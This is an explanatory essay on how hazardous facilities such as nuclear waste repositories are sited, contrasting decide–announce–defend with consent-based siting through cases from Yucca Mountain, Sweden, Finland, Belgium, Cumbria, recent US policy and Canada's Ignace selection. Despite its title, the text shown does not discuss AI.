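# Decide–announce–defend: from nuclear waste siting to AI governance

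## How decide–announce–defend works and why it failed at Yucca Mountain

Decide–announce–defend (DAD) is a way of choosing where to build a hazardous or unpopular facility. A company or government agency picks the site in private with its own experts, announces it, and then defends the choice against the people who will have to live nearby. Developers have used this method to site facilities ranging from halfway houses to power plants. It has a particularly bad record with nuclear waste, and the most prominent American example is the federal government's planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

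Used nuclear fuel, also called spent fuel, is fuel removed from a reactor after it has generated electricity. It stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, compared with hundreds for low-level waste. Most technical specialists want to put it in a deep geological repository, hundreds of metres underground. *Technical safety vs. public involvement* (2010) explains that a suitable formation, such as clay rock, and engineered barriers, such as steel canisters, would keep the fuel away from living things. The United States has no such repository for its used fuel. Davis's *Town Meeting as the Nuclear Option* (2023) reports that at least 86,000 metric tons of it sat in temporary storage at 75 sites in 33 states.

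A country generally needs only one or two repositories, so the waste from electricity used by millions of people goes to one or two districts. Future generations there will bear the risk without having used the electricity. No choice of site can make that distribution fair, which is why much of the argument is about how the site is chosen.

### Where the phrase comes from

*Facility Siting and Public Opposition* (O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson, 1983) describes the model at length and credits the name to Dennis Ducsik, who used it in a January 1978 doctoral dissertation on electricity planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Regulatory Review's *Howard Kunreuther and the Facility Siting Credo* (2024) uses a variant of the name, "propose-defend-build", and concludes that Americans can no longer build large noxious facilities that way.

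Writers on nuclear waste usually contrast decide–announce–defend with its opposite, which the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, calls "engage, interact and co-operate". Le Bars and Pescatore (2004), in *Shifting paradigms in managing radioactive waste*, describe the old model as almost exclusively about technical content, and the new one as giving about as much weight to the quality of the process. Pescatore and Vàri (2004), in *Stepwise Decision Making for the Long-Term Management of Radioactive Waste*, want decisions made in small steps that people can review and, where practicable, reverse, instead of one complete package chosen for all time. They concede that some steps, such as digging a shaft, can't be reversed, and treat these as points at which to stop and check.

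### The three steps

The developer makes the decision in private. According to O'Hare and colleagues, it settles the technical questions with an engineer, market analysts and lawyers, typically without talking to local government or the people the project will affect. The secrecy has an ordinary commercial motive. Most developers cannot force landowners to sell, so they keep quiet until they hold options on the land. By then they have decided that the project is needed, what technology it will use and where it will go, and outsiders have had no chance to object because they did not know about it.

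Governments could get a similar result openly by settling questions in a certain order. In Minnesota in the late 1970s, one appointed official first certified that the state needed a new power plant, and an appointed board then chose where to put it. Opponents who questioned the need complained that officials told them to discuss only the site, according to Citizens League's *Siting of Major Controversial Facilities* (1980). Most of the controversy began only once there was a site to argue about, and by then the state had already settled the question of need, which many people wanted to debate.

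The announcement presents a single package of technology and site, sometimes beside alternatives that look like decoys. In 1974 Central Maine Power wanted to build a nuclear plant on Sears Island, in the town of Searsport. The company took options on land, upgraded roads and started building a weather tower there, while its news releases left people unsure whether the island was its choice or one of five candidates. It opened an information office the following January, but most residents had already taken sides. People can ask questions and organise at this stage, but the plan itself is not open to negotiation.

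The developer then defends the finished proposal before licensing bodies and courts that give yes-or-no rulings. Because the developer has taken a fixed position, opponents take one too, and their main power is to delay or stop the project. They may win changes of detail. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, opponents of a nuclear plant got its cooling water discharged through a tunnel a mile offshore, but this did not address their basic fears. They lost their last legal challenge in 1978, after seven years. The delay had damaged the developer's finances so badly that in 1983 O'Hare and colleagues doubted whether the plant would ever run. One of the two planned reactors opened in 1990, two years after the company filed for bankruptcy.

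### The belief that information cures opposition

People who defend a decision this way usually attribute opposition to ignorance. O'Hare and colleagues call this the engineer's fallacy. Engineers can often settle disagreements among themselves with a few hours of calculation, so they expect a complete and objective study to persuade the neighbours too. If the neighbours still object, the engineers assume they didn't understand and explain again.

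The American nuclear industry tried the remedy for a long time. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), Thomas Wellock of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission divided the history into periods. Until about 1970 the message was "trust the experts". One-way campaigns stressed the safety of reactors, and officials welcomed public hearings because they believed more information could only reassure people. Then a government advisory committee concluded that a meltdown in the larger new plants could release radioactivity past the existing containment, and the authorities had to admit that a disaster was possible. In the 1970s they switched to "trust the numbers" and publicised statistical estimates that nuclear power was far less risky than air travel. The public did not respond well, and critics later found problems in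 the study behind the figures. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry has relied mostly on its operating record.

Michael O'Hare, the first author of the 1983 book, later offered a better account of what a neighbour is doing. In O'Hare (2011), in *Nuclear Waste Facility Siting and Local Opposition*, which he wrote for the US commission that went on to recommend siting by consent, the neighbour faces a choice between accepting a project and opposing it. Opposition costs time, money and stress, but it lowers the chance of construction. In simplified form, it is worth opposing when

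(p₁ − p₂) × L > C

where p₁ is the chance that the facility goes ahead if the neighbour accepts it, p₂ the chance if the neighbour fights, L the loss that the neighbour expects from it, and C the cost of fighting. For someone next door L is large. For a distant beneficiary the stakes are tiny: O'Hare and colleagues work out that an electricity customer who would save $10 a year from a new plant should spend at most $100 worth of effort on supporting it, at a discount rate of 10 percent. A small group with a lot to lose will therefore tend to beat a large group with a little to gain, even when the large group's total gain is bigger. Laws and Susskind (1991), in *Changing perspectives on the facility siting process*, likewise observed that opponents are generally more effective than proponents, and thought "NIMBY" ("not in my back yard") an unfair label for them.

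Information can shrink L if the neighbour has overestimated the danger, but it can also confirm that the neighbour was right to worry. Often the loss has little to do with what the experts measured. *A social license for nuclear technologies* (Hoedl, 2019) describes pulp mills that used to design an expansion, apply for permits and then present the result to the town, which led to lawsuits. When the mills began asking residents first, many of the complaints were about smells and visible steam. Health data would not have resolved these complaints, but the engineers could design out the smells and steam, and legal challenges fell dramatically.

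How people receive a safety claim also depends on who makes it. O'Hare recalls a public meeting about a hazardous waste plant he was promoting as a Massachusetts official. When a man asked whether it was safe, O'Hare asked whether he smoked, whether he drank diet soda, and what he meant by "safe". The audience was furious. O'Hare came to think that the man had wanted to know whether a decent person would raise children near the plant, and that the right answer was "Yes." He separates trust, the belief that someone has your interests at heart, from confidence, the belief that they are competent. Most people, for example, trust their mothers but would not let them perform brain surgery. A technical briefing can raise confidence without raising trust. Hoedl argues that when the briefing concerns a choice the speaker has already made, it tends to come across as condescending and make things worse.

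O'Hare still considers sound engineering necessary for a repository, and expects large gaps in the analysis to be fatal.

### Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the federal government to choose a disposal site by comparing candidates. The Department of Energy was to nominate at least five sites and recommend three for detailed study. In 1986 it recommended Yucca Mountain, Hanford in Washington State and Deaf Smith County in Texas. The Act also let the chosen state veto the site, but a majority in both houses of Congress could override the veto.

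On paper, that was much more open than decide–announce–defend. Davis thinks the trouble started earlier, because the public had never had a meaningful part in nuclear policy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a federal agency in charge of it, kept the states out of nearly all safety questions and moved much of the debate out of the ordinary congressional committees. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not make the agency follow fuller procedures than the statutes required.

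In 1987 Congress amended the Act, dropped Texas and Washington, and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plant. This made the American programme a plain case of decide–announce–defend, because Congress decided before the scientists had finished comparing the sites. O'Hare notes that to some observers the amendment looked more like political power than legal principle, and he warns that ganging up on one state undermines a process from the start. Hoedl argues more generally that a law naming a repository's location leaves little room for genuine engagement and pushes opponents into court.

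The defence lasted more than twenty years. In 2002 President George W. Bush recommended the site, and Nevada's governor vetoed it, using the one formal power the Act gave the state. Congress overrode the veto that summer. The department applied for a construction licence in 2008. Two years later a new administration moved to withdraw the application, or "issued its death certificate", as O'Hare put it.

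So the government won the legal contest and still has no repository. O'Hare and colleagues had warned in 1983 that "Legal Authority is Not Power to Act", and one of their cases resembles Yucca Mountain on a smaller scale. In 1976 Illinois licensed a hazardous waste landfill at Wilsonville under a law that gave the village no say. It ran for four months with little fuss, until residents read that it would take soil contaminated by a Missouri spill of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. An armed crowd gathered to stop the trucks. In 1978 a court ordered the company to close the site and dig up everything it had buried there, although state and federal environmental agencies had sided with the company.

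No waste has gone into Yucca Mountain. Congress stopped funding the project but left the 1987 designation in the statute, so the department had a site it could not build on and no authority to develop another. In 2023, Davis found no effective legal mechanism for making progress.

James Flynn and Paul Slovic reported in 1995, in work that O'Hare cites, that opposition to the repository within Nevada rose with distance from the site. If people had mainly feared leaks, it should have fallen. O'Hare points to stigma: residents of an entire state can dread becoming the "national dumping ground", and can expect house prices to drop because other people will be afraid, whatever the real danger. Slovic and his colleagues had concluded in 1991, in a passage that Hoedl quotes, that opposition to nuclear projects reflected a "profound breakdown of trust" in the people who ran them. The distance pattern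 cannot prove that distrust was the cause, because those nearest the mountain also stood to gain the jobs and already lived beside the federal nuclear weapons test site. Self-interest and familiarity could produce the same pattern.

### Was it really the procedure?

Decide–announce–defend sometimes worked. Maine Yankee, a nuclear plant in Wiscasset, went from first steps in 1966 to operation in 1972. The only organised opponents wanted tighter regulation of the plant, not its cancellation, and the town's property tax revenue grew almost sevenfold. O'Hare says that governments could once impose such projects under pressure of war or as a source of jobs in hard times, but largely lost this power in the upheavals of the 1960s and 1970s. *Public perspectives on the design of fusion energy facilities* (Kawamoto, Hoover and colleagues, 2025), which is critical of the method, reports that communities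 with nuclear plants often come to identify with them and regret their closure. This may partly be because people who dislike living near a reactor tend to move away. The method fails when opponents have the means to stop a project, as they usually have since about 1970.

Searsport fits the critics' argument less well. Central Maine Power used Wiscasset as its model there, and the town was keen, with unemployment at 21 percent in 1977 and most residents in favour of "responsible" development. Much of the opposition came from surrounding communities that would get none of the tax revenue. The nuclear plan then fell through while the company waited for a federal ruling on earthquake faults, and in 1979 state regulators rejected a coal plant on the same island because Maine did not need the power. The company's evasiveness made enemies, but geology and demand forecasts were much of the reason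 the plans failed.

Fear of radiation surely made it harder to site a repository at Yucca Mountain. At the National Academies workshop, the historian Spencer Weart traced that fear from the radium craze of the early 1900s through the mad scientists of popular fiction to the bomb, all well before anyone proposed to bury waste in Nevada. The fear is out of proportion to the deaths. Hoedl compares an estimated 366,000 deaths a year from coal burning in China with an expected total of 4,000 from the Chernobyl accident, yet coal does not arouse the same opposition. But fear of radiation cannot explain the general pattern, because people also fight facilities that hold no radioactive material. The Citizens League found Minnesotans dissatisfied with how the state sited landfills, power lines, hiking trails and scenic rivers, and the lack of early local involvement was among their complaints.

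Politics is a more plausible cause of the failure. Congress singled out Nevada by law, and the state was spared only after a new president took office. A 2018 Stanford University report, which Davis quotes, blames the failure of the American programme on repeated changes to the law, erratic funding and reversals between administrations, but it ranks inadequate public engagement as the most significant cause. That ranking is a judgement, but one argument for it is that a state with no real say in the choice had good reason to wait for a friendlier president. Timetables also matter. A National Academies committee that examined a failed search for a low-level waste site put much of the blame on a law that gave the siting commission 19 months to find and characterise a site.

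The Swiss case is the hardest for critics of decide–announce–defend to explain, because the authorities improved the procedure and then lost by a wider margin. In 1995, 52 percent of voters in the canton of Nidwalden rejected a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste at Wellenberg. The developer's revised plan covered only an exploratory tunnel, allowed later generations to retrieve the waste, set criteria for abandoning the site and extended payments to more municipalities. The canton also appointed a panel of experts with differing views. In 2002, 57.5 percent voted no. *Technical safety vs. public involvement* reports a postal survey of 1,790 households in January 2007, which received 532 replies. Only 6 percent of those who had voted no in 1995 said they had switched to yes.

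Such recollections, five and twelve years after the votes, are not very reliable, but the results of the votes are consistent with them. One reply is that the repair came too late. Many voters saw the second ballot as an affront to the first, and the developer was still offering a single site, which the canton's own panel criticised. The neighbouring municipality of Dallenwil, which the first compensation scheme had left out, voted 62.9 percent against even after the developer included it. The Swiss case is therefore good evidence that better procedure does not win back people who already feel badly treated, but much weaker evidence about a process that starts well. The case also resembles Searsport. Wolfenschiessen, the municipality that would have hosted the repository, voted in favour both times, by about 55 percent, but the rest of the canton outvoted it.

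## How consent-based siting works and where it has failed

In consent-based siting, a developer can build a facility only where the host community has agreed to it. The developer asks for volunteers, studies a site with them, and must then get their formal approval. A community that gives this approval is called a willing host. Much of this approach comes from Howard Kunreuther's siting credo, fourteen guidelines that he and two colleagues drew up over thirty years ago with people who had tried to place unwanted facilities. *Can Collaboration Succeed in Siting a Spent Nuclear Fuel Facility* (2025), a review of American policy, considers the guidelines as valuable now as they were then.

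Countries combine the parts of consent-based siting differently. *Effective and democratic long-term radioactive waste governance* (Dekker and van Est, 2025) compared ten European countries, most of which had changed their approach after the public resisted top-down siting, and found "no universal blueprint".

### The parts of the process

An agency first publishes the safety criteria a site must meet, such as stable rock with little moving water, before it knows who will volunteer. That makes it harder for politicians to pick a site before the criteria are set, as Congress did with Yucca Mountain. But a willing town may have unsuitable geology, which gives the agency a motive to relax the criteria. Dekker and van Est give this mismatch as a cause of delay in Britain.

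Under consent-based siting, towns volunteer to host a facility, instead of a developer choosing the site in secret. But the mayor or council volunteers on the town's behalf, and if residents only hear about it afterwards, the council has decided and announced, just as the developer used to.

Under the old method, the developer also employed nearly all the experts. Funding for independent advice lets a community hire its own, and some countries also fund opponents. But who pays and who picks the advisers can still compromise their independence. In Sweden, the nuclear industry had paid for much of the research on geology and corrosion. In a workshop session recorded in the National Academies' *Lessons from Nuclear Waste Siting* (2022), the historian Arne Kaijser said this conflict of interest was a bigger problem than uninformed critics.

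Staged study splits the single decision on technology and site into steps. A desk study comes before drilling, and drilling comes before a licence application. The community can stop and think between stages. The schedule is hard to get right. Germany had to abandon its target of choosing a site by 2031 because it was too ambitious, while the Netherlands set its date at 2100 and found that nobody felt any urgency. Each stage also costs money and puts reputations at stake, which makes it harder to refuse the next one.

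A right of withdrawal lets a community leave the process without penalty, up to a stated point. In O'Hare's model of opposition, this removes much of the reason to fight at the start, because allowing a study barely raises the chance of an unwanted repository if the community can still leave afterward. The right only has this effect if people believe they will be able to use it. A minister's promise is weaker than a statute, and even a statute may let the national government override the community's refusal.

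Consent-based siting requires a test of willingness: a council vote, a referendum or a poll must establish whether the community agrees, rather than the developer guessing. *Can Collaboration Succeed in Siting a Spent Nuclear Fuel Facility* points out that silence or a show of hands is not enough when many parties are involved. Deciding where to draw the boundary of the electorate is harder, and several searches for a site have failed over it.

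Finally, a benefits agreement compensates the host for a burden it carries for everyone else. It can look like a bribe, or leave out neighbours who share the risk, as the first Wellenberg scheme left out Dallenwil.

### Sweden and Finland

Swedish law makes the nuclear companies responsible for their waste, and they pay into a state fund for every kilowatt-hour they generate. Their joint waste company, SKB, first chose test-drilling sites on technical grounds, and in the 1980s people protested against the drilling crews. The government set up an advisory body, KASAM, whose annual workshops covered ethics and uncertainty as well as engineering. Kaijser credits this with turning SKB away from a purely technical approach.

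From 1993, SKB carried out feasibility studies only in municipalities that agreed to them, using existing data instead of drilling. The first two were in Storuman and Malå, in the sparsely populated north. About 71 percent of voters in Storuman voted no in a 1995 referendum, and about 54 percent did so in Malå in 1997. SKB left both, so later municipalities could see that a refusal ended the matter.

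SKB then concentrated on places that had nuclear facilities or were near them. Two of these, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, went on to full site investigations with drilling. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, for the repository. Oskarshamn was to get the plant that seals the fuel into copper canisters. The two municipalities had already negotiated a development package worth up to two billion kronor, with three quarters going to the one that did not get the repository. Swedish municipalities have a veto, though the government can override it in exceptional cases. Östhammar's council voted to accept the repository in 2020.

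By then publicly funded critics had examined the design for years. According to Kaijser, corrosion experts with no nuclear background showed the nuclear scientists that radiation could cause corrosion, which the scientists had neglected to study. In 2018 the environmental court asked for more evidence on how long the copper would last. Kaijser calls the attitude behind this scrutiny "informed mistrust", and SKB had a slogan along the lines of "don't trust us, check us". The government approved the repository in 2022 and construction began in January 2025, although SKB does not expect to bury fuel before the late 2030s.

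Finland moved faster. Its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gives the host municipality an absolute veto, and in January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, where the Olkiluoto nuclear plant already stood, voted 20 to 7 to accept a repository. Parliament confirmed the decision the next year by 159 to 3. The waste company, Posiva, has dug the tunnels and in 2024 began a trial run without real fuel. Dekker and van Est still expected disposal to start in 2025, but the regulator's review of the operating licence had already overrun several times. Kaijser attributed the quicker progress to strong government backing, less opposition and greater trust in the authorities. He also warned against declaring any of these projects a success before one is running.

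SKB used much the same voluntary procedure in Malå as in Östhammar and got opposite answers. Kaijser stresses that, unlike in Malå, many people in Östhammar worked in the nuclear industry and already trusted it. He doubts that anyone could easily persuade a community to accept an unfamiliar technology that it considers dangerous. The Nordic record is therefore good evidence that a voluntary search can find willing communities and keep them willing for decades, but not that it can create willingness where there was none.

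### Belgium, and the complaint that consent is only a yes or a no

A community with a veto can still have very little influence. If the engineers have already finished the design, residents can only accept or reject it. Critics of consent-based siting object that this is still a form of decide–announce–defend, with a vote added at the end.

Belgium has the best approach to siting so far. In 1994 its waste agency listed 98 zones that looked technically suitable for low-level waste, and every municipality concerned refused. The agency then paid for local partnerships, in which residents, local organisations and municipal politicians worked on the project with its engineers. Anne Bergmans, a social scientist whose team advised on the method, told the National Academies workshop that developers should ask each interested community what the best facility for that place would be and what the community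 would need in order to vote yes, rather than settle a plan first and then look for geologically perfect ground.

Two neighbouring communities, Dessel and Mol, agreed to host the facility when the agency needed only one, so the parties changed the proposal to include both. The partnerships set requirements for safety, health monitoring, information and participation. They also changed the building's design, including its roof and an elevated structure with an inspection gallery underneath. The facility received its nuclear licence in 2023.

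The Dessel project was for near-surface disposal of short-lived waste, which is much easier to accept than used fuel, and the area already had nuclear facilities. Bergmans also reported that by 2022 neither side still considered opting out a real possibility. The partners often renegotiated how to build the facility, especially after local elections. By that stage they could influence the design but could not, in practice, veto the project.

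A veto also gives its holder bargaining power before the vote, because a developer who needs a yes has to listen. That is a fair reply to the critics on matters of design, such as the facility's roof, but a host community still can't decide bigger questions, such as whether the country should keep producing the waste.

### Who counts as the host?

The United States tried early on to find volunteers. The same 1987 amendments that singled out Nevada created the Office of the Nuclear Waste Negotiator to find a state or tribe willing to store used fuel temporarily. Applicants could get $100,000 for a first study and then $3 million or more for further research. A host would receive $5 million a year before the waste arrived and $10 million a year while the facility operated.

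*Can Collaboration Succeed in Siting a Spent Nuclear Fuel Facility* counts 29 organisations that applied or showed strong interest. The office turned down three, which left five counties and twenty-one tribes. Governors' objections and public opposition stopped all five counties. Twelve tribes dropped out, and nine applied for the next round of grants, which four of them received. Congress then eliminated the office, and the process produced no site.

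One of the tribes, the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians in Utah, had used its grants to research fuel storage and believed it was close to a deal when the programme ended. It kept going, and in 1996 it signed a lease with a group of utilities to store 40,000 tons of fuel on its reservation for up to 40 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the project in 2006. But Utah had passed a series of laws against it. Utah's members of Congress got the surrounding land designated as wilderness, which blocked the rail line, and the Interior Department refused another route. A group called Ohngo Gaudadeh Devia joined the state in challenging the licence in court, and the utilities never built the facility.

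Consent-based siting failed in Cumbria, England, when the county and one of its boroughs disagreed. In 2008 the British government invited communities to volunteer for a repository. Copeland and Allerdale, two boroughs in Cumbria, joined along with the county council. Copeland contains Sellafield, the country's main nuclear site. A 2012 poll found that 68 percent of Copeland residents, and 53 percent of residents across Cumbria, favoured continuing to the next stage. On 30 January 2013 Copeland's executive voted 6 to 1 to continue, but the county's cabinet voted 7 to 3 to stop. The government had promised to proceed only if both levels agreed, so the search there ended. One of the county leaders' complaints was that the right of withdrawal was not yet in law.

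So whether the host community was willing depended on whether it was defined as Copeland or as the whole of Cumbria, and no fact about public opinion could settle which definition was right. At Wellenberg, too, the host municipality voted yes and the canton outvoted it. A narrow boundary gives the decision to people who will get most of the jobs and excludes others who share the risk or the stigma, while a wide one lets people with little at stake overrule a village that wants the project. The least bad course is probably to settle the boundary before anyone volunteers, and to require the consent of any government that could later stop the project.

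### Do payments buy agreement?

The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested the effect of money in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). In 1993 interviewers asked 305 residents of the Wellenberg area whether they would accept the repository in their community, and 50.8 percent said yes. The interviewers then asked again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident, and support fell to 24.6 percent. The amount offered varied by survey group, from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year. When the interviewers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

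Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute this to crowding out, in which people who would accept the repository as a civic duty stop seeing it as one when they are offered payment. Respondents could also have taken a large payment as a sign of a large danger, but few said they had. However, the answers had no consequences, and the same people answered both questions within minutes, so some may have said no to the paid offer just to show that they could not be bought. In the real vote of 1995, Wolfenschiessen still voted in favour when the developer was offering payments to the municipality. The survey is strong evidence against offering people individual cheques, but much weaker evidence against offering money for a town's schools and roads.

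Critics of payments usually worry about the opposite result, that the money will too easily persuade people who need it. If a community accepts radioactive waste because it has no other way to pay for a clinic, its consent means little. The Negotiator's programme provides some evidence for this worry, since tribes made up twenty-one of the twenty-six applicants it accepted.

But taking the payment away would leave the community poor, and a host without compensation would carry the burden for nothing. It is also somewhat patronising for outsiders to decide that a tribal government cannot weigh an offer, and most of the tribes that took an interest later withdrew. A developer can reduce the pressure by paying for the study whatever the answer, and by delaying the main payment until the community has judged the safety case. The Swedish package went further by giving the larger share to the municipality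 that was not chosen for the repository. None of these measures removes the inequality that makes the offer tempting.

New Mexico has used its bargaining power over a longer period. It hosts the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which opened in 1999 as a deep repository for waste from the American weapons programme. The state has received hundreds of millions of dollars in federal money, much of it for roads that keep shipments out of towns. After an accident closed the plant in 2014, the state negotiated a $73 million settlement for roads, water systems and emergency preparedness. In 2023 it won more oversight of the plant and a federal promise to look for another repository outside New Mexico. Surveys found that New Mexicans' trust in the Department of Energy gradually rose.

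### American policy since 2012

After the Obama administration stopped work on Yucca Mountain, it appointed the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future. In 2012 the commission recommended consent-based siting and cited progress in Canada, Finland and Sweden. The Department of Energy published a draft process in January 2017 and later narrowed its aim to interim storage. Its plans offered interested communities federal money and a right to withdraw. In early 2025 the department changed the name from "consent-based" to "collaboration-based" siting.

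Private companies meanwhile sought licences without waiting for consent. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a storage site in Andrews County, Texas, against the state's objections. Texas sued, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against it by 6 to 3. The majority held that Texas could not challenge the licence in court because it had not been a party to the licensing proceeding. It did not decide whether the commission had the power to license such a site. Even with a federal licence, Holtec gave up on a similar site in New Mexico later that year, after the state had banned such storage.

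In January 2026 the Department of Energy tried a different approach. Its *Request for Information on Establishment of Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) invited states to propose sites where companies would make fuel, reprocess used fuel and dispose of waste, perhaps alongside reactors and data centres. One source told Rorie (2026), in *DOE solicits information from states on nuclear lifecycle hubs*, that states might prefer this to a request to take waste alone. That seems to have been right. The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) reports 28 applications from 26 states, and Portuondo (2026), in *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home*, describes Republican politicians competing for the fuel.

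In July, Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho signed memorandums of understanding. Idaho's required any final host agreement to "provide for the acceptance of out-of-state used nuclear fuel" (Idaho Capital Sun, *New nuclear campus deal would require Idaho to accept, store spent nuclear*), although a 1995 settlement restricts such shipments into the state. On 1 December the department chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to continue, and they are now starting to draft host agreements (Patel 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*).

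At the state level this is largely consent, because states applied freely and are not yet bound. The State of Oklahoma's *Memorandum of understanding with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2026) describes a document that commits no money, authorises no facility, and lets either side leave if they have not signed a host agreement by 30 September 2026. Nevada never had that option. Starting with the governors also deals with the obstacle that stopped every county in the Negotiator's programme.

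The request leaves out most elements of consent-based siting below the state level. It gives towns and tribes no veto or right to withdraw, and it includes no test of their willingness. It provides no money for independent advice, and the states that responded had to cover their own costs. The department did ask what resources communities would need to understand the risks, and it encouraged benefit agreements. But it wanted the first facilities running in about 2027, preferred states with "more ambitious timelines", and offered to keep confidential any information about who was interested in which location. It said the purpose of outreach to communities, tribes and environmental groups was "to build support". A state could follow all these terms and still choose a site in private, announce it and defend it to the people who live there.

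States can add the missing parts themselves. Starling, in *An Oklahoma Solution to a National Challenge*, calls Oklahoma's process "voluntary and transparent" and lists social licence, a community's continuing acceptance of a project, among its concerns. Each state decides whether residents get a vote. A survey of more than 2,000 Americans, cited in *Can Collaboration Succeed in Siting a Spent Nuclear Fuel Facility*, found that 56 percent wanted the local population to have a veto over a storage site, while 27 percent wanted the governor to have both a voice and a veto. The 2026 programme instead puts the governor ahead of the local population. Utah's proposed campus is in Tooele County, according to KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*. The state spent years blocking the Skull Valley Band's project in the same county.

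## Canada's search for a willing host

Canada has gone much further than the United States in finding a willing host for its used nuclear fuel. In 2024 an Ontario township and a First Nation both agreed to move ahead with a repository, and a federal review is under way. Reaching that agreement took 46 years, and many other First Nations say that too few people were asked.

### From an engineering concept to a national plan

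In 1978 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a federal company, began developing a way to bury used fuel in the granite of the Canadian Shield, the ancient rock under much of the country. Three years later the federal and Ontario governments agreed that nobody would look for a site until the concept had passed a public review. Canadians could therefore argue about the concept before any town was being considered as a site.

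A panel led by the former diplomat Blair Seaborn reviewed the concept from 1989 to 1998. It concluded that the company had, on balance, shown the concept to be safe enough for that early stage from a technical perspective, but not from a social one, and that the concept had not been shown to have public support. The panel advised the government not to start looking for a site yet and to have an agency independent of the nuclear companies take over. The panel treated public support as a requirement the concept had to meet, whereas a developer following decide–announce–defend would have left it to communications staff once the design was sound.

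Parliament took only some of this advice. The Nuclear Fuel Waste Act of 2002 required the companies that own the waste to set up and pay for a new body, the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO). A federal minister oversees it, but it is not the independent agency the panel wanted. The NWMO had three years to compare a deep repository with storage at the reactors and storage at one central site.

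After a national study and dialogue, the NWMO recommended a combination, which it named Adaptive Phased Management. The fuel would go into a deep repository in stages, with monitoring, a way to retrieve it, and chances to change course as knowledge improved. The government adopted this plan in 2007, and the Government of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository* still lists "willing and informed host communities" as part of it. Unlike Finnish law, however, the 2002 Act gives communities no veto, so a Canadian community's power to refuse depends on the plan and the NWMO's own promises.

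### From 22 communities to two

The NWMO opened its search in 2010. It considered only areas where at least one community had asked to learn more, and a community could leave at any time before signing a final agreement. Twenty-two communities came forward. The first was Ignace, a township of about 1,200 people in northwestern Ontario. The NWMO's *Activities in the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation-Ignace area* describes each stage of the process there.

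In August 2010 Ignace's mayor and council asked for an initial screening, which checked existing geological information for anything that would rule the area out. It found nothing obvious, and in November 2011 the council asked for a preliminary assessment, which began with two years of desk studies. Then aircraft surveyed the bedrock and geologists mapped it on the ground. Between 2017 and 2022 the NWMO drilled six boreholes, each a kilometre long, into the Revell Batholith, a mass of granite-like rock about 35 kilometres west of Ignace, between the township and the reserve of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. A committee of residents helped people follow the work, and in 2022 the NWMO and the township began publishing studies of the likely effects on housing, health care and jobs.

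Other communities also entered the process, and the NWMO dropped most of them. In November 2013 it finished desk studies of the first eight, three of which were in Saskatchewan, and kept four. By early 2020 only two areas remained, Ignace and South Bruce, both in Ontario. South Bruce, a farming municipality near the Bruce nuclear plant on Lake Huron, is in the territory of Saugeen Ojibway Nation, which consists of two First Nations.

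### The repository that Saugeen Ojibway Nation refused

Saugeen Ojibway Nation had just stopped a different repository. Ontario Power Generation, a provincially owned utility and one of the NWMO's funders, wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level waste 680 metres under the Bruce site, in the municipality of Kincardine. Kincardine signed a hosting agreement in 2004, and in a telephone poll soon afterwards, 60 percent of residents supported the repository and 22 percent opposed it. In 2015 a federal review panel recommended approval.

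But in 2013 the company had promised not to build without the Nation's support. On 31 January 2020 the Nation's members voted against the repository by 1,058 to 170, and the company dropped the plan that year.

The company kept its promise even though no statute required it to and a federal panel had sided with the project. This is good evidence that a voluntary commitment to a First Nation can have force. Familiarity with nuclear plants seemed to build trust in Östhammar, but the vote suggests that it doesn't always. Saugeen Ojibway Nation had also lived beside reactors for half a century, but governments had put them there without asking it. Familiarity may build trust only among people who had some say in the plant or got jobs there.

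### The decisions of 2024

The NWMO meant to choose between its two areas by the end of 2024, so four communities had to make up their minds.

Ignace went first. On 18 March its council unanimously approved a hosting agreement worth about C$170 million over roughly 80 years. About 640 residents voted the following month, and 77 percent said yes. *Selecting Canada's nuclear waste disposal site* (Lowey, 2025) also reports this result. The council confirmed the township's willingness in July. It was sensible to let residents see the terms before they voted, but their council had already signed the agreement they were voting on.

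South Bruce held a binding referendum in October. Turnout was 69 percent, and the yes side won by 78 votes, 1,604 to 1,526, a small margin for a project meant to last 175 years. The municipality would have received about C$418 million over the life of the project.

Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation followed in November with a vote open to all its members. The NWMO's *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation confirms it is a willing host community* (2024) does not report the turnout or vote count. The Nation's statement, which Lowey quotes, was more cautious than that title: "The yes vote does not signify approval of the project". Members had agreed to detailed environmental and technical assessments to determine whether the site was safe and suitable.

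Saugeen Ojibway Nation was still considering the project when the NWMO chose the Ignace area on 28 November. The NWMO's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada's deep geological repository* (2024) attributes the decision to the safety of the site and the willingness of its hosts. By then only the Ignace area had a yes from both its municipality and its First Nation, so the deadline had largely determined the choice. The NWMO at least did not treat Saugeen Ojibway Nation's silence as consent.

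### Whose consent?

Ignace and Wabigoon Lake both say they made a free and informed choice. Chief Clayton Wetelainen called hosting the fuel "one of the most important responsibilities of our time" and said his nation could not leave the problem to future generations. Wabigoon Lake also kept more control than most hosts. It is running its own regulatory process under Anishinaabe law alongside the federal one, and the NWMO has agreed to comply with the conditions it sets. ReNew Canada's *NWMO submits Initial Project Description for Canada's deep geological repository* says the process reflects the Nation's authority "to review and decide on development within its territory". This gives the Nation much more say than the single yes or no that critics of consent-based siting complain about.

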